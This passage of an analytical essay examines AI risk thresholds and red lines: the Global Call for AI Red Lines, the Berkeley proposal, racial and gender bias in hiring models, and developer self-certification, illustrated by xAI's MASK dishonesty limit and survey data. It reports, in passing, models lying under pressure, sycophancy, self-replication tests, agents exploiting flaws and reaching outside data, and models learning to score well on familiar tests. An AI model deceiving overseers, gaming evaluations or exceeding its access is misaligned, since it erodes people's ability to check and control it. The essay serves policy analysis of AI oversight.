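To reassure supporters of open-source AI, Hubinger also wrote that there is "a capabilities benchmark below which open-source is fine". This is a permission, which defenders of a minimum do not usually concede, and he counted it among the policy's attractions. Companies find thresholds easier to accept because most of their current work falls below them, so people promoting a threshold will often be tempted to describe that work as fine.

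### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, took the argument to governments in September 2025. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly, urges governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

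The organisers' list of frequently asked questions describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Rival governments may agree on little else, but all of them want to avoid disasters that cross borders. The campaign's supporters accept that such a minimum leaves a lot out. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls red lines "a crucial minimum baseline" and "not a complete solution for all AI risks", and leaves the rest to other arrangements, including technical standards, incident reporting and emergency plans. The organisers also attach further duties to some of their own examples. Alongside a ban on AI systems that secretly manipulate children, they ask for child-rights assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, because the harm builds up slowly and may be hard to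 see.

They also recommend red lines as a way to prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". A company could quote that phrase to defend anything short of a red line, although the phrase covers only safe innovation.

The most persistent criticism is that the call contains no red lines. Its text names none, and its organisers offer examples without endorsing any of them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the director of CeSIA, defended this choice against Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, in a thread there called *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*. Habryka was glad that the project existed, but wrote that "none of these lines seem very red to me". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had just told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka replied that AI had already crossed that line, because current models help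 a little with biological weapons, and asked whether Guterres wanted to ban all AI development immediately.

He thought the campaign's examples had similar problems. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and models keep getting better at tests of self-replication, with no obvious point at which to stop them. He also made up some bad red lines in the same style, including a ban on AI systems that take water from communities that are short of it, and said he could not clearly distinguish them from the campaign's.

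Segerie replied that the line about weapons was Guterres's, not the campaign's. He said that including a specific red line in the call would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team was unsure of the wording. He wanted negotiators to settle the lines and a technical body to define them in detail and update them. He accepted that a threshold might be arbitrary, arguing that regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft could have set limits with one zero more or fewer, but that having limits is what matters.

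Segerie is right that an arbitrary threshold can still be useful, just as a speed limit of 50 is useful even though 48 would have done as well. His answer on vagueness is weaker, because it mostly postpones the problem. The signatories have agreed that there should be limits, but not on what those limits are. As an example of a red line already in use, the organisers cite OpenAI's rule for halting development at its Critical level for cyberattacks. But that rule allows development to continue under some conditions, and OpenAI used that allowance when it released GPT-6 Astra.

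In Habryka's example about weapons, the threshold "never lowers the barriers" leaves no room below it for a company to exploit, but it is useless as a line because models have already crossed it. A developer can stay under the Berkeley threshold, at which a model is "substantially more useful" than other sources, but some risk remains below it. The same is true of any threshold that allows models to be released. Defenders of thresholds therefore can't answer the permission objection by drawing a stricter line, and have to say what should happen below whichever line they draw.

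The organisers have since become more specific. In December 2025 they brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. Segerie later reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026. The organisers nevertheless chose to call for such a limit. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published in September, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, "until it can be done safely". The statement doesn't give a number either, but it identifies the danger governments should start with.

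### When nobody has to do the rest

The comparison with the minimum wage can also help the critics. Pay rises above the legal minimum where workers are scarce or unions are strong, but elsewhere many employers pay exactly the minimum, and in practice it becomes the normal wage.

Suppose a threshold forbids a 1% chance of catastrophe and a model's risk is 0.9%. The developer could cut the risk to 0.3% for a million dollars, but the threshold gives it no reason to spend the money. The defenders are still right that forbidding risks above the threshold doesn't logically permit those below it. But they also said that other duties would apply below the threshold. If nobody is bound to carry out those duties, a developer can leave the risk at 0.9% without breaking any rule.

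The Berkeley duties bind nobody, since Raman and colleagues offer their work as "a starting point or supplementary resource". They are also less definite than the thresholds. The proposal calls for "adequate" investments in safeguards after a developer finds a small increase in risk, but it sets no amount or deadline. The other Seoul promises are voluntary too, and outsiders can much more easily check whether a company has published a framework than whether it has invested enough in security. The rights that GPD cites do have legal force, but a right to privacy gives little guidance on how hard a company should work to keep its model from helping someone cause a pandemic. Courts can punish carelessness after a disaster, but *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that penalties can't deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of control.

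A threshold does have some influence on models below it. Because tests are imprecise, a sensible company will leave a margin below the threshold, and Google acted before it had to because of its early warning. This influence is strongest close to the threshold. If a company is confident that its model is far below, the threshold gives it little reason to add even a cheap safeguard that would make the model much safer.

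If developers had to prove that they were below the threshold, even those who believed their models were safe would have work to do. An article from the World Economic Forum (2025) argues that a useful red line must be hard to comply with, requiring rigorous testing and monitoring of the whole system and not just a simple filter on the model's answers. But the OECD essay, which calls for such proof before release, doubts that developers of current language models could supply it. If that is right, a strict demand for proof would for now amount to a ban, and its supporters would be defending something much stronger than a minimum.

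### What a text needs in order to set a minimum

The easiest addition is a sentence stating that staying below the threshold does not make a model safe or satisfy any other duty. This would stop readers from taking silence as approval, but it would not make anyone reduce a risk.

For that, each duty below the threshold needs a trigger, an action and a deadline. The Berkeley rule about confidence intervals already has the first two, because it calls for a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold. The duty to invest in safeguards could take the same form. A developer that detected a small increase in risk might have 60 days to publish a plan for addressing it, and might have to complete the plan before releasing a more capable model.

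A commenter on Hubinger's post made two further suggestions that would help. Before a company relaxes any cautious default, it should need an argument that outsiders have reviewed, which would make an inconvenient minimum harder to lower. It should also publish two policies, one that it will follow alone and another that it would follow if its competitors did the same. By making the second policy stricter, the company would admit that the first falls short of what it thinks is needed. If the two were identical, readers could conclude that the company considers its minimum enough.

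A company could write all of this into its own policy and still ignore it. The text therefore also has to give someone outside the company the power to check whether it meets its duties below the threshold and to penalize it if it doesn't. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect ask for an authority with legal powers and for auditors who choose their own tests and can publish what they find. Governments have not yet agreed to create either internationally. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and for "credible and independent oversight" on 24 November 2026, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline.

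## The objection that catastrophic thresholds sideline present harms

A minimum standard protects people only from the harms it covers. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, people in industry and civil society criticised the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park for concentrating on speculative dangers and neglecting harms that were already happening.

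Critics who say that intolerable-risk thresholds sideline present harms may mean that the thresholds cover only catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They may instead mean that harm that builds up from many small events can never reach a threshold designed for a single disaster, or that work on thresholds takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Anyone can check what the thresholds cover by reading the policies, but it is much harder to find out where the money would otherwise have gone.

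### What the thresholds cover

The companies are open about the narrow scope of their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says these frameworks should cover risks that a model makes worse than existing tools do, that could cause severe and widespread harm (tens of billions of dollars in damage, for example), that have a credible way of happening, and that could be instantaneous or irreversible once they start. These criteria produce the usual list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

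Discrimination in hiring has few of these features. Human recruiters discriminate too, a single rejection is not a catastrophe, and the damage builds up over years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one framework that considers only outcomes that are "instantaneous or irremediable", which excludes harms that grow slowly and can still be remedied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery among the prominent risks that get less emphasis.

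Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that most frameworks have no trigger for racial discrimination, but named two that cover it in some form. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. The Seoul commitments do not prevent other companies from covering such harms.

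The Forum treats catastrophes separately because they may come with little warning, so a company has to decide in advance when it would stop. This is a good reason, because no one can undo a pandemic the way an employer can withdraw a biased hiring tool after complaints. But it explains only why catastrophes need a special rule, and does not settle what limits should apply to other harms.

### Small biases across many employers

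Hiring is a good example of how small harms add up. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the candidate had a distinctively Black or White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer about 94% of the time. In the remaining pairs, it chose the White candidate 953 times and the Black candidate 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

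A gap that small is hard to notice in any one office. But if employers used the model to screen a million applications from Black candidates, those candidates would get about 21,000 fewer interviews than White candidates with the same records.

A capability test would miss this bias, because such tests look for difficult things a model can do, such as planning an attack, and turning down a qualified applicant takes no special ability. A comparison with existing risks could also miss it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which Black names lowered the rate at which employers made contact by 2.1 percentage points. (Gao and colleagues use the experiment's figure for applicants to the same employer, which is 1.6.) GPT-3.5-turbo's marginal risk over human recruiters was therefore close to zero,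 even though the people it turned away were still harmed.

A developer could test for bias directly, but the result would depend on the task. A model could pass a test on interviews and still suggest lower pay for women. In the interview study by Gao and colleagues, every model released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and most also favoured women. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions that had the same work history, education and skills. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from the wording of the résumés, which described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic".

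Testing a model also doesn't show how employers use it. Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, faces a lawsuit from applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. One says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and Workday replies that it "made none of the decisions they challenge", because each customer turns on and configures the features. If that is right, even a perfect test of Workday's models would not show how a particular employer treats older applicants.

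The harm may also depend on whether employers share a model. If someone applies for ten jobs with a 50% chance of rejection from each, and the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten will reject them is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If all ten employers use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 50%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found 42 models from one vendor, pymetrics, that each screened applicants for several companies. Applicants would have needed to send 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. These were hiring algorithms, not frontier models, but employers could come to share a frontier model in the same way.

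*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that sharing an algorithm need not leave more people without work. If employers all rank the candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate and the second must choose from the rest, so someone the first employer rejected can still get the second job. The same number of people may end up unemployed, though not necessarily the same people. The argument applies best to employers who work down a ranking until they fill a post. It works less well if the software applies a fixed pass mark, because an applicant's score does not rise when better candidates find jobs elsewhere. Settling the question for a particular industry would require studying its employers together, not just testing one model.

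### How the Berkeley proposal changed

Criticism of this kind changed the Berkeley proposal. The November 2024 draft covered only malicious use. Raman and colleagues held an online workshop in December, and by February 2025 they had concluded that the most likely "insidious" risks would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains, for example through large-scale discrimination or automation that nobody had prepared for.

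They now warned against "over-indexing on specialized thresholds at the expense of tackling current AI hazards", citing work by Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who also disputes that companies should set the limits. They added toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption to their list, and asked that thresholds account for less severe harms that compound.

The new thresholds are harder to apply than the one for weapons. A model reaches the threshold for socioeconomic disruption if it can displace many jobs "without adequate mitigations", such as a basic income, and leave large groups with no way to support themselves. No developer can test for that before release, and only a government can introduce a basic income.

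For discrimination, the threshold is a bias score worse than "acceptable industry standards" that leads to a substantial disparity in outcomes, so the industry would help decide how much bias is acceptable. Raman and colleagues also suggest comparing how often different groups get a good outcome, and say that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity. GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap would fall within that range if the model approved more than about 11% of White applicants (2.12 ÷ 0.2 = 10.6). The million applicants in the earlier example could therefore lose 21,000 interviews without the model reaching the threshold.

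The proposal addresses slow harm better when it calls for regular audits that compare outcomes between groups over time. These audits could detect a pattern that no single test would reveal, but they would need employers' records, so a developer could not carry them out alone. Raman and colleagues accept that the work has to be shared. They want researchers and civil society to assess how severe such harms are, regulators to set the acceptable level, and developers to keep their models within it.

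### Children's safety and human rights

Other proposals start from AI's effects on people. At the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025, 76 experts discussed red lines for children's safety and human rights as well as for weapons and loss of control. The ideas The Future Society reports from the event had notable support but not full agreement.

To protect children, participants wanted to forbid AI systems from encouraging self-harm or suicide, and to forbid the public release of systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. They also wanted to keep a system off the market if its persuasiveness, or the emotional attachments it creates, threatened the autonomy of a large share of its users. Governments would regulate AI for children about as strictly as medicines, with independent audits before release and monitoring afterward through incident reports and periodic outside "health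 checks". Such monitoring deals with slow harm more directly than a capability threshold can, because it continues after the model has passed its tests.

Psychological harm would still be difficult to prove because it often appears late and varies from person to person. Several participants feared that nobody would ever act if companies insisted on "quantifiable evidence". Others warned that broad bans could restrict children's freedom of expression.

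On human rights, participants proposed that AI systems should not decide criminal sentences or other life-altering legal questions, and that governments should not use AI to target people for their political beliefs. They also wanted people to have the right to challenge any AI-driven decision that materially affects their lives. That right might help a rejected job applicant, though one person rarely sees enough decisions to recognise a pattern.

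Global Partners Digital published *Drawing the Line* on 3 July 2026, shortly before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The paper derives its red lines from human rights law, which already requires limits on practices that cannot be shown to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The group would ban systems whose harms are inherent in their purpose, because no safeguard is enough. Its examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Randolph made a similar case in 2024, pointing out that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics already prohibited mass surveillance and social scoring.

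A ban of this sort avoids the problem of accumulation, because nobody has to decide how many cases of social scoring are too many. It does much less to address biased hiring. Screening job applications does not in itself violate anyone's rights, and better design can reduce the bias. By Global Partners Digital's own test, hiring software therefore needs regulation but not a red line.

### Whether one policy should cover every harm

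Within a year of the first safety frameworks, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* defended their narrow scope, arguing that developers "can and should" address present and future risks at the same time but can use separate policies to do so. OpenAI, for example, had a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks and a Safety Systems team for the misuse of current products such as ChatGPT. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that many developers have broader policies for the risks their frameworks leave out.

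The law divides the work in a similar way. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires ongoing monitoring, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These rules apply to the hiring system itself, where the discrimination happens, whether or not it contains a frontier model. For hiring, this seems better than asking the developer of a general-purpose model to foresee how thousands of employers will use it.

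The division of labour works only if the other policies are adequate, and the Federation of American Scientists had doubts about that. It compared the cumulative risks of AI with climate change, where no single company's emissions cause rising seas, and called unilateral commitments "poor tools" for such problems. It also worried that companies with impressive frameworks might make governments feel less need to regulate. That would be a serious problem for the division of labour, because reducing present harms depends most on laws that governments still have to pass and enforce.

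Calling too many things intolerable is also risky. Under the Berkeley proposal, a model reaches the toxicity threshold if it "complies with requests for generating illegal toxic content". Taken literally, this threshold would apply to nearly every capable model, since users can get around most safeguards. If companies crossed an "intolerable" threshold with each release and nothing much happened, they might take the threshold for biological weapons less seriously too. The Berkeley thresholds reduce this risk because not all of them call for a halt, and crossing one might only bar a model from certain uses.

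A harm does not have to be enormous to be intolerable. Randolph mentions that US regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after just a few deaths. The ban named one product and one remedy, and it did not weaken the rules for nuclear plants. A vague threshold that companies cross all the time would weaken the word "intolerable", whether it covered smaller harms or catastrophes.

### Whether catastrophic risks crowd out present ones

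The best experimental evidence on attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Across the studies, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

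Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks. The 0.12 increase was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

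One result, from the second study, did suggest distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The effect did not recur in the larger third study, where ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The uncorrected p-value for that difference implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's looks unlikely. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

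Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion after participants read a few headlines, not the budgets of companies or regulators. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a manager who assigns ten engineers to biological weapons risk has ten fewer for everything else. The experiments weaken the claim that talk of catastrophe makes the public stop caring about discrimination, but they don't show whether a safety team that spends its year on a threshold neglects other work.

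Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, which provides some evidence about research effort. AI safety grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Because the conferences were growing, the number of ethics papers still rose from 318 to 1,213, though it might have risen faster if safety had not become so popular.

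Thresholds can explain only a little of this growth. Of the 2,182 safety papers, just 28 dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, scheming, control or biological risk, the subjects closest to what the thresholds cover. Most were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. But Silva found that only about 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. Several studies have found that toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem even though the filters are safety measures.

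Attention to severe risks can also bring funding for work on present ones. At the Seoul summit, where companies promised to set their thresholds, the UK government announced £8.5 million for research into AI's effects on society, including deepfakes. In an interview with Computer Weekly, Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data dismissed the companies' voluntary promises as a way to put off real regulation, but said the summit's main benefit was that it paid more attention to known harms.

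## The objection that developers certify themselves

The companies that made those voluntary promises also decide what the promises require. A developer chooses which dangers deserve a threshold, writes the threshold, picks or designs the tests, judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the policy later. A company in a hurry to release a model could tilt any of these decisions slightly in its favour without saying anything false.

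The objection applies even if everyone at the company is honest, because people who have spent a year building a model may think it safer than an outsider would.

### The history of one threshold

xAI, which makes the Grok models, once published a threshold precise enough for outsiders to follow it through most of these decisions. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, dealt with two kinds of danger, malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, a model qualified for release if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

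MASK uses 1,000 questions to compare a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A lying rate of one in two would mean that the model lied about half the time when it had a reason to, not that half of its everyday answers were lies.

xAI chose a test of honesty because deception might make a loss of control more likely. A post on LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the risk that a powerful model pursues goals its developers did not intend. That seems a little too strong, since a model that lies to its developers is harder to control. But MASK can't show whether a model is able to copy itself or resist a shutdown, and xAI did not explain why it drew the line at one in two and not, say, one in ten.

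About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that exceeded the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI explained why it considered the result acceptable, and the explanation may have been reasonable, but nobody outside the company had to agree with it before the release.

In November 2025, Grok 4.1 came in just under xAI's limit of one half. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* gives dishonesty rates of 0.49 and 0.46 for its two versions, up from 0.43 for Grok 4, even though xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training the model to be honest. With 1,000 questions, a result of 0.49 has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily have been above the limit. The model passed under xAI's rule, although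 the Berkeley proposal would have called for a larger test.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version of 30 December, kept the criterion unchanged. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was measuring honesty with "a modified version of the MASK dataset". Changes of this kind can improve a test, but they also mean that a score of 0.49 may no longer stand for the same behaviour as before.

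xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, dropped the limit and sets no other numerical threshold. The final decision on a model now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new policy improves on the old one in some ways, since it adds harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and commits xAI to estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be. But without a numerical threshold, an outsider would find it much harder to show that a model had failed.

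xAI dropped its other numerical limit at the same time. That one had allowed the release of a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The limit sounds strict. But if a model answered 5% of such questions at random, someone who tried 20 of them would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20).

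### Starr and the question of who decides

Khlaaf and West would object even to a much better threshold if a company had set it alone. Their paper, which is mainly about military AI, draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped pioneer probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how likely a technology is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

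Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should find out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would reduce the risk. The public, through its representatives, should then decide how much of the risk to accept in return for the benefits. He regarded experts who also made that decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

The separation makes sense because people can agree on the figures and still disagree about what to do. Suppose one accident disables one person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. Both cause 365 days of disability. Starr observed that some people would consider the year-long disability worse, because each further day harms the same person more than the last. Others would add up the days and consider the accidents equally bad. More accident data would not settle this disagreement.

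Khlaaf and West accuse AI laboratories and AI safety organisations of taking over the public's role in deciding how much risk is acceptable. When a company declares that the remaining risk is low enough, it decides how much danger, and how many deaths, everyone else should accept. They say the companies justify this by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks, while corporate secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the companies' conclusions.

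They argue that companies have been free to substitute "arbitrary risk tolerances" of their own because no society has yet agreed on thresholds for AI. They want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?", and they expect the answer to include a number of deaths that society will accept. Beck would probably not have welcomed this, since he attacked official limits for permitting a little poison. Their objection therefore conflicts with his, which treats the kind of official figure they want as a concession.

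Khlaaf and West illustrate such figures with the levels that engineers use for safety functions such as an emergency shutdown. The least demanding level allows the function to fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and the most demanding allows at most 0.01%. xAI's limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions would fall in the least demanding level, although the comparison is loose because answering one such question is far from causing an accident.

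The separation is less strict in Starr's own work. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, based on the risks that people routinely accept, and a far lower target for designers. Experts can therefore propose thresholds as well as calculate risks, provided that somebody else can reject the proposal. By that standard, the problem is that no legislature or regulator has to approve a company's threshold, not that the company publishes one.

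The paper is less convincing about the dangers themselves. In April 2025, Khlaaf and West treated much of the concern about models' capabilities as speculative. They wanted developers to test each system for a particular use, as aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft. This works for a system that selects military targets, but less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer can't know in advance that a stranger will use it to attack a hospital's network. That danger is also hard to call speculative after OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws. But the paper's complaint about who decides still holds, and is even stronger if the dangers are serious, because it is then less acceptable for a few companies to decide about them alone.

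Researchers at the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West both work, extended the complaint in 2026. In an article for *Nature* on 22 September, Khlaaf argued that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves, and that AI should face the same "independent oversight and meaningful penalties" as other high-risk industries. On 30 September, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Boyan Milanov described the industry's calls for regulation as attempts to set its own standards. Milanov's claim about motives is hard to test, but it implies that a government could not fix self-certification by copying a company's policy into law.

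Khlaaf also said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped OpenAI's agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. If so, a developer could set elaborate thresholds for unusual dangers and still neglect the routine precautions that an outside inspector would check first.

### What the experts wanted

Specialists in AI policy mostly share the worry about conflicts of interest, though they don't want to exclude the companies. Schuett and colleagues, a team from the OECD, Oxford and GovAI, invited 379 experts to take part in their survey in September and October 2024, and 166 did. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These were some of the averages:

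| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| AI companies should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 0.79 |
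| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts surveyed disagreed most with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds. But they were fairly comfortable with companies testing their own models, as long as someone else could check the results.

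The participants were also less enthusiastic about the general public than Khlaaf and West are. Asked whose advice should go into a threshold, they gave academic and research institutions an average rating of 1.43, civil society 1.28, AI companies 1.12 and the public 0.66. Some doubted that most people know enough about the technology to give useful advice. Starr would probably have answered that the public's job is to say how much risk it will accept, which does not require knowing how a model works.

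The 0.00 for a strict decision rule is a problem for anyone who wants to remove discretion from the process. Such a rule might, for example, bar a company from releasing any system above a given level of risk. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lack of support mainly to how unreliable current risk estimates are. If an estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, an automatic rule could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Somebody therefore has to use judgement, and the survey suggests that it should not be the developer alone.

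These figures are limited because every question was optional, and only about 127 people answered the ones about who should set thresholds. The survey included no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so its design may have implied that they are. Some participants found the fixed answer options too restrictive, and Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive. The answers also date from 2024, before most companies had published a safety framework for the experts to judge.

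About a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector, and they disagreed with the rest on some points. They agreed less strongly that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (an average of 0.5, compared with 1.3 for the others). They were also less concerned that weaknesses in current tests make capability thresholds hard to apply (0.7 compared with 1.5). Schuett and colleagues report differences between the groups for only five statements, none of them about conflicts of interest or who should set thresholds, so the survey can't show whether people in industry view those questions differently. The comparison may also rest on as few as 12 private-sector participants, since their five averages all match whole numbers of twelfths.

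### What the companies have put in writing

Outsiders can check a company's thresholds only if its policy gives them something to check and a means of checking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, examines twelve companies' policies for both. The researchers graded the policies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant that the policy did not mention a practice, and 100% meant that its treatment of the practice could hardly be better. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

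Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. xAI scored 16%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a good part of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one other company has already promised.

Starr wanted the public to make the decision, but the public is almost entirely missing from these documents. No company described a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about it. Executives usually make the final decision, as they did at OpenAI with Astra. Anthropic's policy at the time left the decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI scored well for letting its board reverse such decisions, but the board is still part of the company.

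Outside checks were rare and often narrow. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, promised yearly external audits of whether it was following its policy. Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. An auditor checking only that would have approved Grok 4.1 at 0.49 without asking whether 0.5 was a sensible limit. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

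The grades describe documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. The standard is deliberately demanding, because it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company is doing 18% of what safety requires.

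SaferAI disclosed that it also had a conflict of interest, having helped write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%. Independent reviewers often depend on the industry they review for work or information, so outside review reduces self-interest without removing it. SaferAI dealt with this sensibly by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so that anyone can dispute them.

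The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the general picture, noting that external audits are missing and that companies have kept their voluntary promises unevenly.

### What developers can say in reply

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. They can test a model during training, and they have usually learned how to get the most out of it, which matters because a poorly run test can miss a dangerous ability. They also employ many of the people who design safeguards, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a reason to give companies incentives to develop better safeguards. The experts supported that idea (1.20). Taking testing away from developers altogether would probably make the tests worse.

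In Starr's terms, though, this knowledge qualifies a developer to measure the risk but not to decide how much of it other people should bear. Similarly, a surgeon has to ask for a patient's consent despite knowing much more about the operation.

A developer that knows the test can also train for it, even unintentionally. xAI uses a language model to judge how harmful a model's behaviour is during training, and reduces the model's reward accordingly. This is a sensible way to discourage lying, but a better score on a familiar test may then show only that the model has learned to behave well on questions of that kind. The experts agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it (1.20). Keeping some of the tests secret from the developer would help, but that requires an outsider.

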